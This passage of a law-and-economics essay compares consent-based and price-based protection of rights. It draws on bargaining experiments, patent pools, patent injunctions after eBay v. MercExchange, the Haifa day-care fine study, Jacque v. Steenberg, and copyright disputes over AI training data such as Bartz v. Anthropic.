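When the holder had a clear veto, most pairs reached a deal even though the buyer didn't know the holder's value. Agreement was slightly more common under damages (88% versus 81%), but the difference could be due to chance. Doubt about who owned the right hindered agreement much more. After a refusal, buyers gave up 96% of the time if the holder had a veto, but only 19% of the time if an unreliable court would decide. Croson and Johnston suggest that holders with an uncertain claim were reluctant to sell because they might regret selling a claim the court would have upheld.

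Under both the veto and the damages rule, some holders probably sold a right that they valued more than the buyer did. A holder who drew a ten valued the right more than the buyer did, but could keep at most $5 after refusing an offer. About a third of holders should have drawn a ten, and more than 80% of offers were accepted, so some of those holders probably accepted. In most real disputes, holders lose less from delay and can refuse more easily.

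### When takers hold back

Bar-Gill and Engel also removed the uncertainty about values. In their Hamburg experiment, each owner earned the token by counting the ones in ten tables of ones and zeros. Both sides knew it was worth 48 to the owner and 24 to the taker. The owner could offer the taker money not to take it, and the taker stated the lowest sum they would accept. Each student made these choices under seven remedies, and the experimenters then picked one remedy at random for payment.

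| If the taker took the token | Owners who made an offer | Pairs that made a deal | Takers who would take without a deal | Tokens that stayed with the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid nothing | 58% | 44% | 33% | 81% |
| Paid 6 | 86% | 44% | 30% | 83% |
| Paid 12 | 85% | 39% | 26% | 84% |
| Paid 18 | 83% | 35% | 34% | 78% |
| Paid 24 | 75% | 35% | 44% | 72% |
| Paid 30 | 73% | 31% | 51% | 65% |
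| Had to return it | 55% | 23% | 37% | 100% |

Under the first six remedies, the token stayed with its owner, the efficient result, in 77% of cases, but only 38% of pairs made a deal. Most of the other tokens stayed with their owners because takers left them alone, even though many of those takers could have profited by taking them. At the other extreme, about half of the takers without a deal were ready to pay 30 for a token worth 24 to them.

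Bar-Gill and Engel explain the failed deals by differences in what people thought was fair. They sorted the students into three types according to how their offers or demands changed as damages rose from 6 to 30:

- *Negative types* offered or demanded less as damages rose. This is what economists would expect, since an owner who will receive more compensation has less to lose, and a taker who must pay more has less to give up.
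- *Flat types* named much the same sum whatever the damages were, perhaps because they wanted both sides to end up equally well off.
- *Positive types* offered or demanded more as damages rose, in line with the view that compensation makes a taking more acceptable.

Of the 95 takers, 49 were positive types and 27 were negative. Of the 95 owners, 33 were positive and 39 were negative. As a result, stronger remedies widened the gap between offers and demands. With damages of 6, the average offer and the average demand were both about 19.5. With damages of 30, owners who made an offer proposed 18.2 on average, while takers demanded 24.8. Bar-Gill and Engel conclude that weak protection may help trade when a lawmaker doesn't know who values the thing more. They would still choose a property rule when the owner is known to value it more, because no bargain is then needed.

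The owner in this experiment always valued the token more, so the students were bargaining over payments to stop a wasteful taking. No one had to buy a veto from an owner who valued the token less. The results are therefore better evidence of a weakness in liability rules than of how people bargain around a veto. If a court sets damages too low, the owner can in theory pay the taker to stay away, but most of these pairs made no such deal, even though they knew each other's values and had no lawyers to pay.

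### Holders who give up their vetoes together

Companies that repeatedly need one another's rights have often done better. Merges (1996), in *Contracting into liability rules*, argues that they can turn their vetoes into a system of set prices. The best-known example is ASCAP, the American society that licenses performances of its members' music. A radio station buys one licence and may then play any song in the catalogue, and the society divides the money among its members. With 5,000 songwriters and 1,000 stations, separate licences could require five million agreements, but a society needs only 6,000.

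A songwriter who joins has agreed to a liability rule, but the price comes from an organisation that represents its members. Merges thinks people in the industry can set better prices than a legislature and can change them more easily when conditions change. (The arrangement isn't wholly private. Under an antitrust decree, a federal court sets the fee if ASCAP and a music user can't agree.)

Patent pools do something similar for inventions. In a pool, companies license their patents together, often because each needs the others' patents to make a product. Three leading sewing machine makers formed the first documented American pool in 1856. *Institutions For Intellectual Property Transactions* (Merges, 1999) describes the pool as one of the clearest examples of a private liability rule, since a standard method of valuing patents replaces a separate negotiation over each one.

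Some supporters of property rules took Merges to have found an advantage in starting with a veto, because holders can bargain from a veto to a set price but perhaps not in the other direction. *Contracting Around Liability Rules* (Lemley 2012) disputes this, and a review in Jotwell credits it with showing that parties can also contract out of an inefficient liability rule. García's *Super-Statutory Contracting* gives examples of copyright owners who made private deals for stronger protection, even though a statute let others use their work at a set price. If companies can bargain from either starting point, the success of ASCAP is weaker evidence for starting with a veto.

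A patent pool is easiest to form when its members both own patents and need other people's, because each gives up its own veto but escapes everyone else's. A company that owns one essential patent and makes nothing has less to gain, and may earn more by staying outside and charging separately, like the last farmer on the pipeline route. But manufacturers can be better off with an incomplete pool, as *Patent Pool Outsiders* points out. This would happen if bringing the outsider in raised the pool's royalty by $1 a unit, while dealing with the outsider separately cost each manufacturer only 60 cents a unit.

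Governments have also helped create and end pools. KEI's *Survey of Patent Pools Demonstrates Variety of Purposes and Management Structures* lists the American aircraft pool of 1917 under government policy, and Bittlingmayer's *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement* records that the Department of Justice later challenged it. Antitrust officials have reason for concern, because companies that should be competing can use a pool to fix prices. Buyers can avoid an overpriced pool if its members keep the right to license their patents independently. Lerner, Strojwas and Tirole (2005) examined the terms of 63 pools and found that members were more likely to keep this right when their patents complemented one another.

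People mostly remember the patent pools that formed, but counting only those would make bargaining look easier than it is. KEI's list also includes several pools that were only proposals at the time, such as a 2005 plan for patents connected with the SARS virus. Barnett (2016), in *The Anti Commons Revisited*, takes the more useful approach of examining whole industries, including cars, aircraft, oil refining and early radio, to see whether companies overcame conflicting patent claims.

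### Where a sale is likely

A misplaced veto is most likely to be sold when the holder is a business, expects to deal with the buyer again and loses money by refusing. Farnsworth expects more bargaining between companies with a lot at stake, because a company that habitually ignores what it could earn by selling will suffer large losses. A neighbour who wins an injunction against another after a long lawsuit will probably keep it. When the dispute is between a company and a family, as in *Boomer*, only the company is likely to treat the right as a business asset. Most of the *Boomer* neighbours did settle after the appeal, but by then the court had decided that the plant could stay open, and only the sum was in dispute.

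Two neighbours who won't bargain over an injunction probably won't bargain to correct a badly set damages award either, so a low chance of a sale does not automatically favour damages. A judge who expects no bargain has to compare the risk of giving a veto to the wrong side with the risk of setting the wrong price. When smoke or noise affects only a few people, choosing who gets the veto may be easier than setting the price, since it can take less information to tell which side values its interest more than to measure either value.

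The largest gap in the evidence concerns companies. Farnsworth remarks that corporate disputes, such as those over patent validity, deserve their own studies but have not yet had them. For land, researchers could take every injunction a group of courts granted over several years and search the property records for later agreements that released the losing party. They would also need to interview people who settled early, who may be the most willing to sell. In the laboratory, Bar-Gill and Engel's experiment needs a version in which the token is worth 24 to the owner and 48 to the taker, who can get it only by buying it.

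## Patents after eBay v. MercExchange

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. For most of the twentieth century, American courts protected patents with a property rule. An owner who proved that someone had infringed a valid patent could almost always get an injunction. *Patent Policy and American Innovation After eBay* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe 2018) traces this practice to a 1908 Supreme Court decision. The Court ended the practice in 2006, in *eBay v. MercExchange*. Judges now decide case by case whether an infringer must stop or may carry on and pay. This is probably the largest switch from consent to official prices in modern American law, and economists have tried to measure its effects.

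### The case and the four-factor test

MercExchange owned patents on methods of selling goods online, and one patent covered eBay's "Buy It Now" button. It had licensed its patents to other companies and offered eBay a licence, but the two could not agree on terms. MercExchange sued in 2001 and won about $30 million in damages. The trial judge refused an injunction, reasoning that a company that sold licences and didn't use its own patents would suffer no irreparable harm. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, reversed because its general rule was to grant an injunction in all but exceptional cases.

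The Supreme Court rejected both approaches as too sweeping. In its opinion, which WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, publishes in full, the Court required a patent owner who wants an injunction to show four things:

- The owner has suffered an irreparable injury.
- Money would not be adequate compensation.
- The balance of hardships between the two sides justifies an injunction.
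- An injunction would not harm the public interest.

Justice Thomas wrote for the Court that creating a right "is distinct from the provision of remedies for violations of that right". Coleman and Kraus would disagree in part, since they treat whether others need the owner's consent as part of the content of the right.

All eight justices who took part agreed on the test, but seven of them signed one of two concurring opinions that differed on how to apply it. Chief Justice Roberts, with two colleagues, wrote that courts had granted injunctions in the vast majority of patent cases since at least the early nineteenth century. He thought this unsurprising, because it is hard to protect a right to exclude people by letting them use the invention and pay. Justice Kennedy, with three colleagues, replied that some companies now used patents mainly to collect fees, and could use an injunction "as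 a bargaining tool to charge exorbitant fees". Kennedy thought damages might well be enough if the invention was only a small part of a product.

The case then went back to the trial court, where in 2007 the judge again refused an injunction, although eBay had infringed wilfully (Seaman 2016, *Permanent Injunctions in Patent Litigation After eBay*). In February 2008 eBay bought the patent and two others for an undisclosed sum. Unlike the neighbours in Farnsworth's study, the two companies made a deal after years in court, but by then the patent's owner no longer had much hope of an injunction.

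### How a minor patent becomes expensive

Kennedy was concerned about *holdup*, in which a patent owner threatens a shutdown to charge more than the invention is worth. Suppose a company designs a phone and expects to sell ten million. One small feature uses a patented method that saves ten cents a phone compared with an unpatented alternative, so the method is worth $1 million. If the company had known about the patent while designing the phone, it would have paid no more than $1 million. An equal split of the gain would have given the owner $500,000.

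Suppose instead that the company learns of the patent just as the phone goes on sale. To switch to the alternative, it must redesign a chip for $20 million and keep the phone off the market for months, losing $40 million in profit. It would also lose the $1 million that the method would have saved, so an injunction would cost it $61 million in total. The owner makes no phones, so it would gain nothing from the shutdown itself. But if the two sides equally split the $61 million that a licence would save, the owner would get $30.5 million, or 61 times the royalty they would have agreed on at the start.

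Even a doubtful patent can bring in a large sum this way. If the patent has only a 30% chance of being upheld, the owner's expected gain from going to trial is still about $9.2 million, and the company may well settle for that amount. A court that awarded damages instead of an injunction could overestimate the proper royalty fivefold, at $2.5 million, and still come much closer to the value of the invention.

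The last farmer on the pipeline route could also demand too much, but the pipeline company could find the farm on a map before spending anything. Patents are harder to find. Mezzanotti and Simcoe describe fields such as software and semiconductors in which the patent office issued huge numbers of vaguely worded patents, sometimes four or five years after the inventor applied. Companies in these fields often infringed minor patents without knowing it.

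Their main example is the BlackBerry, an early smartphone made by Research in Motion. NTP, a company that made its money by enforcing patents, won $54 million in damages for past infringement and an injunction that the court suspended during the appeal. The patents covered only a small part of the technology, but the injunction threatened the whole BlackBerry system. Research in Motion settled for $612.5 million, about half its annual revenue, and the patent office's appeal board later found several of NTP's claims invalid. The settlement isn't directly comparable to the damages, because it also removed the threat to future sales. Still, Mezzanotti (2017), in *Roadblock to Innovation*, quotes a patent lawyer who thought the case would have settled for a tenth as much if Research in Motion had been sure of avoiding an injunction.

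### Using an invention first and paying later

Critics of *eBay* worry that if the worst that can happen is an order to pay a reasonable royalty, a company may do better to ignore patents and wait for a lawsuit. An essay from the Cato Institute complains that some people in business and policy now openly recommend this "efficient infringement". It contrasts this with 1986, when Kodak had to close its instant camera division after infringing Polaroid's patents.

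Suppose a fair licence costs $5 million. A company that uses the invention without asking has a 50% chance of being sued, and if sued, it spends $2 million on lawyers and loses half the time. On average it pays $1.25 million in royalties and $1 million in legal costs, less than half the price of the licence. American courts can award up to three times the damages against a wilful infringer, but even if they always awarded the maximum, the average cost would be $4.75 million, still slightly less than the licence.

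The odds in this example are plausible. Seaman cites a study in which patent owners won only 26% of the cases that reached a final judgment, and a survey that found a median cost of more than $5 million for suits with more than $25 million at stake. For the owner of a modest patent, as for the owners of cheap land in Munch's study, a lawyer may cost more than the claim is worth.

Courts could separate the two problems by asking whether the infringer could have found the owner and made an offer first. Calabresi and Melamed distinguished a thief from a driver in this way. But Seaman reports that early research found little connection between wilful infringement and injunctions. The test also gives companies a reason not to look for patents they may be infringing, since an infringement is harder to call wilful if the company didn't know about the patent.

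### Who still gets an injunction

Seaman collected 218 decisions from May 2006 to December 2013 in which a patent owner had won at trial level and the infringer opposed a permanent injunction. He and his assistants classified each case by hand. Judges granted 72.5% of the requests, compared with about 95% before *eBay*, but the rate depended heavily on who was asking:

| Type of case | Requests granted |
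|---|---|
| All cases | 72.5% |
| The two sides competed | 86% |
| The two sides did not compete | 21% |
| The owner was a patent assertion entity | 16% (4 of 25) |
| Pharmaceutical patents | 92% |
| Software patents | 53% |

A *patent assertion entity*, often called a "patent troll", is a company that mainly licenses patents and sues over them. Judges granted about 80% of injunction requests from other patent owners. In an earlier Federal Trade Commission count of only 49 decisions, owners who used the patented invention got an injunction 83% of the time, and those who didn't got one 43% of the time.

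The pattern makes some economic sense. A company that loses customers to an infringing rival may find it very hard to prove how many it lost, or what it would have charged them. If an owner only sells licences, its loss is mostly the licence fee, which can be estimated from earlier licences. Courts have therefore kept something close to a property rule between competitors and moved towards a liability rule elsewhere. But the test is less predictable than a fixed threshold like Iowa's, because a judge weighs all four factors after the infringement.

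These rates probably understate the change, because owners who expect to be refused don't ask. According to figures Seaman cites, requests for permanent injunctions fell from 3.3% of all patent cases in 2000 to 0.6% in 2012. If judges granted 95% of the earlier requests and 75% of the later ones, the share of cases ending in an injunction fell from about 3% to less than 0.5%, mostly because fewer owners asked. The figures somewhat exaggerate this fall, because a rule change around 2011 made owners file separate suits that they would once have combined, which raised the number of cases. Acri's *Injunctive Relief in Patent Cases*, which covers cases filed between 2000 and 2023, also found that both requests and grants fell after *eBay*.

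Seaman's sample has other limits. Patent assertion entities account for only about 12% of his decisions, though they may have filed almost half of all patent suits. The sample also excludes all disputes that settled, where the threat of an injunction matters most, and it does not follow cases to appeal. Holte and Seaman (2017), in *Patent Injunctions on Appeal*, found that the Federal Circuit was more likely to uphold the grant of an injunction than a denial, so patent owners did somewhat better in the end than the trial decisions suggest.

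### Did innovation suffer?

If patents encourage research mainly because owners can refuse to license them, research should have fallen after 2006. If holdup was a serious burden, research should have risen among the companies most exposed to it.

Mezzanotti tested this by comparing companies that faced different risks of a patent suit. He measured how often patents led to litigation in each of more than 400 fields of technology, then calculated each company's exposure from the fields in which it held patents. Among almost 20,000 companies, those with greater exposure increased their patenting more after the decision. For a company with exposure one standard deviation higher than another's, patent applications rose by 3% more, or nearly one extra patent over two years. Among publicly traded companies, the same difference in exposure went with an 8% relative rise in research spending as a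 share of assets.

Companies also file weak patents to defend themselves, so more patents do not necessarily mean more inventions. Mezzanotti found that the average quality of patents, measured by later citations, did not fall at the more exposed companies. These companies also became relatively more likely to produce a patent among the most cited in its field.

This design can show only that some companies gained relative to others, and it doesn't measure total innovation. The same 8% gap would appear if the exposed companies had changed nothing and the rest had cut their research by about 7%. That seems unlikely for drug companies, which still get injunctions in nearly every case, but the comparison can't rule it out for every industry.

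Mezzanotti and Simcoe looked at the totals. They tracked patents, research spending, venture capital and productivity before and after *eBay*, and also compared computing and communications with the life sciences and other manufacturing. They found no sign that innovation had declined. They don't claim to have measured the effect of the decision itself, because many other things changed in the same years, including a 2011 law that made it cheaper to challenge patents. A harmful effect could be hidden by growth that had nothing to do with patents. Their argument is that anyone who believes the harm was large now has to explain what offset it. (Intel, which as a large manufacturer has an interest in weaker injunctions, helped pay for the study.)

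Startups might be more vulnerable, since a patent may be their only valuable asset. Christian Helmers and Brian Love studied venture-backed startups founded between 2002 and 2005 (reported in Comparative Patent Remedies, *Helmers and Love on Injunctions and Venture Capital*, 2026). They compared startups in medical technology and in software and information technology (IT) with those in other industries. After *eBay*, the two groups were no more likely to close than the others. Medical technology startups were generally more likely to reach a third major round of funding, but those with patent applications were less likely to get their first. Software and IT startups were also less likely to get a first investment.

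Those lower rates of first investment are the best evidence for *eBay*'s critics in these studies. They don't settle the matter, because the sample includes only companies founded before the decision and so can't show whether weaker patents discouraged people from founding new ones.

A simulation can hold the rest of the economy constant. The legal scholar Andrew Torrance and the computer scientist Bill Tomlinson built a game in which players invent, make and sell imaginary products and can enforce patents against one another. In their 2009 results, players innovated less when they could patent their inventions than when everyone could use every invention freely. This comparison bears on whether to have patents at all, but it doesn't isolate the effect of replacing an injunction with damages. Players in a game also don't have to raise money for years of research.

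Defenders of *eBay* point to the lack of any measurable decline in innovation and to the gains at companies that faced the most lawsuits. The Federalist Society's *The Deterioration of Appropriate Remedies in Patent Disputes* counters that little evidence beyond anecdote shows that patent assertion entities deter innovation by small startups. The studies are evidence against the claim that *eBay* badly damaged American innovation as a whole, but they are much weaker evidence about small groups of inventors, such as those who need a patent to raise their first money.

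### The campaign to bring injunctions back

The RESTORE Patent Rights Act, introduced in Congress in 2025 as H.R. 1574 and S. 708, would create a presumption that a patent owner who proves infringement should get an injunction. The infringer could try to rebut that presumption. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

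The federal government has meanwhile tried to influence how courts apply the existing test. In June 2025, the Justice Department and the patent office filed a statement in *Radian v. Samsung*, which later settled (Comparative Patent Remedies, 2026). They filed another in *Collision Communications v. Samsung* on 27 February 2026 (A&O Shearman, *DOJ And USPTO Urge Courts To Consider Injunctions For Non‑Practicing Patentees*). They argued that even an owner who doesn't use a patent can suffer irreparable harm, because patents are hard to value and damages hard to calculate.

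Supporters of requiring consent make the same argument about unusual land, but with patents it also counts against injunctions. If a judge can't tell what an invention is worth, the owner and the infringer may not know either, and Krier and Schwab point out that bargaining and valuation tend to fail together. An injunction spares the judge from setting a price, but the price the parties then agree on may reflect the cost of a shutdown rather than the value of the invention.

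Collision Communications doesn't sell products that use its patents. In October 2025, a jury found that Samsung had wilfully infringed four of them and awarded Collision $445 million. Collision then asked for an injunction on one patent, the only one with much time left to run. On 17 May 2026, Judge Rodney Gilstrap accepted half of Collision's case but refused the injunction (FindLaw, *Collision Communications, Inc. v. Samsung Electronics Co., Ltd*).

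Gilstrap rejected Collision's claim that continuing infringement is always enough to show irreparable harm. He also refused to treat owners who don't use their patents as a lower class of owner. Collision had hoped Samsung would build its design into its products, which would have helped Collision win other customers, but Samsung used the technology without choosing Collision as a supplier. Gilstrap found that the lost opportunity and the continuing infringement together amounted to irreparable harm, and that money was not an adequate remedy.

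Collision lost on the other two factors because it had to prove them and offered few specifics. It said Samsung could easily comply with a narrow order, but at trial it had sought a larger award by arguing that there were no adequate alternatives to its technology. Any owner in a holdup dispute faces this problem, because an invention that is harder to replace is worth more in damages but also makes an injunction cause more hardship. Samsung did little better. It cited its 370,000 employees and its 30% share of the American smartphone market, and Gilstrap answered that no company is "too big to be enjoined".

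Because neither side presented much evidence on hardship or the public interest, the outcome depended largely on who had the burden of proof. Under the RESTORE Act's presumption, Samsung would have had that burden, and the judge might well have granted an injunction on the same evidence.

Commentators disagree about how much the ruling helps other owners. Crouch (2026), in *Categorical Rules Cut Both Ways*, considers it a middle ground under which some companies of this kind can still win. ip fray's *NPEs seeking U.S. patent injunctions won’t benefit* argues that the finding of irreparable harm was clearly wrong, because Collision lost its opportunity 12 years earlier, when it had a different business model. This is a serious objection to the part of the finding that relied on the lost deal, because an injunction can only prevent future harm.

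Collision has appealed to the Federal Circuit to overturn the refusal, according to Law360's *Federal Circuit Told Injunction Against Samsung Is Warranted*. In September 2026 a technology trade group, the CCIA, joined a brief on Samsung's side. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Joins Amicus Brief in Samsung Patent Case*, quotes the CCIA president's view that Collision wants the injunction only as a "bargaining tool", the phrase Kennedy used 20 years earlier. Mullin (2026), in *The Justice Department Wants To Give Patent Trolls More Power*, likewise argues that a patent on one smartphone feature shouldn't let its owner threaten the whole product line.

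The trade group's objection is too broad if it means that any owner willing to sell should lose the veto, because under a property rule every such owner uses the right to refuse as a bargaining tool. The narrower objection, to holdup, is that the price reflects money the infringer has already sunk into the product. A judge could reduce that problem without giving up consent by delaying the injunction until the infringer has had time to design around the patent. In the phone example, if the company could redesign the chip for $20 million without interrupting sales, the most it would pay for a licence would fall from $61 million to $21 million. Collision proposed a delay of one month.

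## When the taker can always afford to pay

Samsung can pay the $445 million that a jury awarded to Collision and go on selling phones. A set price deters a taker only if the money matters to the taker, and a given sum matters less to a richer one.

### Need and wealth

Economists usually measure how much people value something by what they would pay for it, which depends on their wealth as well as their need. Suppose two people with bad knees have an equal need for the only ground-floor flat in a building. One has $50,000 and the other has $5 million. If each would give up 2% of their wealth to live there, the first would pay $1,000 and the second $100,000. By this measure, the flat is worth a hundred times as much to the richer person.

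Now suppose the poorer person lives in the flat, and a court lets the richer one take it for a set price. If the price is $1,100, it covers the poorer person's loss and both end up better off. A rich taker does not make a holder worse off if the holder is fully compensated.

But courts often award less than the loss. Suppose the court sets the price at $700, and the richer person wants the flat a quarter as much as the occupant does. The richer person would still pay up to $25,000, so the taking goes ahead, and the gain measured by willingness to pay is $24,000. As a share of wealth, though, the occupant loses something worth 2% and gets back 1.4%, while the taker gains something worth 0.5% and pays almost nothing. If a dollar matters in proportion to the share of a person's wealth it represents, the taking does slightly more harm than good.

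Wealth also makes a price a worse test of need. When takers' gains ranged from $0 to $100, Kaplow and Shavell's charge of $50 deterred half of the takers. If takers have the same needs but a hundred times the wealth, their gains range from $0 to $10,000, and the same charge deters only one in 200.

### When a fine becomes a price

A small payment can also fail to deter people of ordinary means if it changes how they see what they are doing. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., and a teacher had to wait with the children of parents who came late. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for arriving at least ten minutes late. The monthly fee was 1,400 shekels, and a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels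 an hour. The centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks.

| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may have feared some unstated consequence, such as losing their child's place, and learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen. Or the fine may have led them to see the teacher's patience as a service they could buy rather than a kindness they shouldn't abuse. Both explanations fit the fact that lateness stayed high after the fine ended. The money went to the centre's owner, so the teachers who stayed late got nothing extra.

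The same two economists repeated the study in ten centres. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005) reports that late pick-ups again rose under the fine and rose further when it ended. The increase was larger among families who had often been late before. Other researchers later described a day-care centre to participants in an online survey, who said that a fine would make them come late less often. Their answers returned to the starting level once the fine was gone. People may not act as they expect to in an imagined situation, but the survey is still a reason not to treat the day-care result as a general law.

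Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would deter parents. Their finding therefore applies to fines that people can easily afford, and a very rich taker can easily afford fines that would ruin most people.

### "Not a question of money"

The mobile-home company in *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes* treated the penalty for trespass as a cost of delivery. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's opinion (1997), Harvey and Lois Jacque, a retired couple, owned about 170 acres of farmland. Steenberg had sold a mobile home to their neighbour and asked several times to deliver it across their field, because the only other route was a private road with a sharp curve and up to seven feet of snow. The Jacques refused each time. They had lost land worth over $10,000 to other neighbours through adverse possession and were wary of letting anyone onto their property.

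On the day of delivery, Steenberg's assistant manager asked Harvey Jacque how much money it would take to let the home cross his field. Jacque answered that it was not a question of money. Two employees testified that the assistant manager then told them to get the home in any way they could, which he denied. The employees cut a path through the snow and hauled the home across the field. The sheriff's department gave the assistant manager a $30 citation.

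The field suffered no measurable damage, so the jury awarded $1 for the trespass, plus $100,000 in punitive damages. The trial judge struck out the punitive award because Wisconsin law had required some compensatory damages before a jury could punish. The state's Supreme Court restored it. The justices recalled an English judge's story of an intruder who walks up and down outside the window of a gentleman at dinner, then offers him a halfpenny for the harm. They reasoned that the Jacques had lost the power to keep others off their land, which was a real harm even though nobody could measure it in money.

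The judges also reasoned that the award had to exceed Steenberg's profit from trespassing in order to deter the company. Steenberg delivers mobile homes for a living and would face the same choice again. If trespassing cost only $31, the company would make money by doing it.

Clearing the road would probably have cost far less than $100,000, so a smaller award could have made this one trespass unprofitable. The rest of the award makes sense as punishment, or as a way to make up for trespasses that nobody reports. The justices admitted that a ratio of 100,000 to 1 would be hard to defend if $1 had truly measured the harm, but they refused to limit punitive damages to a fixed multiple.

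### Remedies that don't depend on the holder's loss

Suppose a taker gains $10,000 from a taking that costs the holder $1,000, and the holder successfully sues half the time.

| Remedy | What the taker pays after losing | Taker's expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | $1,000 | +$9,500 |
| Surrender of profits | $10,000 | +$5,000 |
| Compensation plus $24,000 in punitive damages | $25,000 | −$2,500 |

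Disgorgement, the surrender of profits, takes away the whole gain, however rich the taker is. But a taker who sometimes escapes liability still profits overall. The court must also work out how much of the profit came from the taking, which is easy when a thief resells a stolen painting and very hard when the taking is one patented part of a phone. Punitive damages can make up for the chance of escaping liability, but a court that sets them too high will deter people from useful activities near the limit of what the law allows.

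An injunction can work however much the taker can afford to pay, because a judge can raise the penalty for disobedience until the taker obeys, and can send individuals to jail. But it helps only if the holder learns of the plan in time to reach a court, and the Jacques had a few hours at most.

Some countries scale fines to income instead. In Finland, the fine for serious speeding is set as a number of days' income, so everyone loses a similar share of what they earn. In 2023 the businessman Anders Wiklöf was fined €121,000 for driving at 82 kilometres an hour in a 50 zone. European data-protection law similarly sets a company's maximum fine for the most serious breaches at 4% of its worldwide turnover. Turnover is a crude measure, because a supermarket chain with thin margins can have a higher turnover than a much more profitable software company.

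### The economists' reply

Many economists think damages should not depend on the taker's wealth. If damages equal the harm, they argue, rich and poor takers have the same reason to avoid causing it. Suppose a careless delivery would do $1,000 of damage and $600 of care would prevent it. A billionaire and a student would each save $400 by taking care. The argument is strongest for companies, which don't have needs and are supposed to maximise profit. A large company has no more reason than a small one to pay $1,000 when it could pay $600.

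If the court charged the billionaire $5,000 for the same harm, he would spend up to $5,000 on preventing it, and $4,000 of that could be waste. Kaplow and Shavell argued in 1994 that it is better to redistribute through taxes. An income tax discourages people from earning. Making the rich pay more in court does too, and it also distorts how much care they take. A tax also reaches every rich person, not just those who happen to harm someone.

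The reply works only if damages cover the full harm and holders can sue. The Jacques could sue, but compensatory damages would have given them nothing, because nobody could measure their loss. A tax helps a particular holder only if the government collects it and spends it on people like them. And a better tax system won't satisfy someone who thinks the Jacques were entitled to refuse, because the company would still have crossed the field.

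I think the economists are largely right about ordinary accidents, and a careless billionaire should pay the same damages as a careless student who causes the same harm. But when someone deliberately takes something after the owner has refused, damages based on harm leave the decision with the taker.

### What AI developers took

The largest current dispute of this kind is over the books, news articles, songs and pictures that companies copy to train AI models. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until it predicts the copied material well. The author still has the book afterwards, but may lose a licence fee, sales to readers who use the model instead, and control over who uses the work.

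In American law the main defence is *fair use*, which permits some copying without consent. Judges weigh four factors. In the AI cases, the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the work have mattered most. A developer who wins on fair use pays nothing. This is Calabresi and Melamed's rule three rather than a liability rule, because the entitlement belongs to the developer.

Three rulings point in different directions:

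- In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training the chatbot Claude on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not.
- Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a second California judge also ruled for the developer, but only because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. In a summary of the cases by the law professor Contreras (2026), the judge's view appears as "usually not fair use".
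- In September 2026, the Third Circuit, in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* (2026), ruled against a startup that had used 2,243 of Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law, to train a rival legal search engine.

The Third Circuit's decision is the first by an American appeal court on AI training and fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Its reach is uncertain because ROSS's system only returned passages from existing judicial opinions, and ROSS openly set out to replace Westlaw. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the ruling as a disservice to fair use, so writers' groups are divided. Whether AI training is fair use remained unsettled in early November 2026, according to Williams (2026), *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*. In New York, OpenAI has asked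 a judge to rule in its favour without a trial in a group of cases that includes the *New York Times*'s.

In all these cases, authors count lost licence fees as harm, and Copyright Alliance (2026), a rightsholders' group, argues in the OpenAI litigation that robust markets for such licences already exist. But a developer owes a fee only if it needs permission, which is what the court has to decide. For that reason, both California judges refused to count these fees. The existence of a market can show that bargaining is possible, but not who should have the entitlement.

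### Three thousand dollars a book

*Bartz* ended in the largest known American copyright settlement. In July 2026 a judge approved a payment of $1.5 billion for more than 482,000 books, about $3,000 each, and copyright holders had filed claims for 91% of the books, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The judge rejected arguments that the sum was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). The settlement resolved claims over the pirated copies but did not include a licence for future training.

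Whether $3,000 is a lot depends on what you compare it with. In September 2025, the month Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval, Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. The settlement came to about 12% of the money raised and 0.8% of the company's value, equivalent to $400 for someone with $50,000.

The payment looks much larger when compared with the cost of obeying the law. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies, many of them duplicates or outside the settlement. At $20 each, buying that many books would have cost $140 million, less than a tenth of what it paid. A payment that large should deter a company that expects to be caught. But a company that saw only a one-in-ten chance of paying $1.5 billion would have an expected payment of $150 million, barely more than the price of the books. It might gladly pay the difference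 to release a model a few months sooner.

American copyright law lets the owner of a registered work claim from $750 to $150,000 for a wilful infringement without proving harm, so the damages Anthropic faced before the settlement were not a measure of anyone's loss. For 482,000 books, they could have been anywhere from about $360 million to $72 billion, and the upper end would have threatened even a company of Anthropic's size.

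In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 per title for a voluntary three-year AI training licence, with the same amount going to the publisher. The $5,000 total is more than the *Bartz* payment, but the licence gave permission to train, which the settlement did not.

### Asking, opting out or paying a set royalty

Developers say they can't ask everyone. A model may learn from millions of works whose owners are unknown or impossible to find, and any one work contributes very little. They also compare training to reading, which requires no licence. The digital-rights group EFF warns that restricting training would endanger the freedom to learn from existing works. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), from the trade group CCIA, likewise defends training as fair use. Some supporters add that a duty to license everything would give China an advantage.

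Authors and publishers answer that a machine that produces summaries and imitations for millions of customers is not like a reader. If it replaces the works it learned from, fewer people will be able to make a living writing new ones. They also deny that asking is impossible. In *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, Jurcys and Fenwick (2026) count about 280 licensing deals by April 2026, including one between OpenAI and News Corp reportedly worth over $250 million. They also quote an investor in the music generator Suno who said he probably wouldn't have invested if the company had begun with deals with record labels. Suno later signed a deal with Warner.

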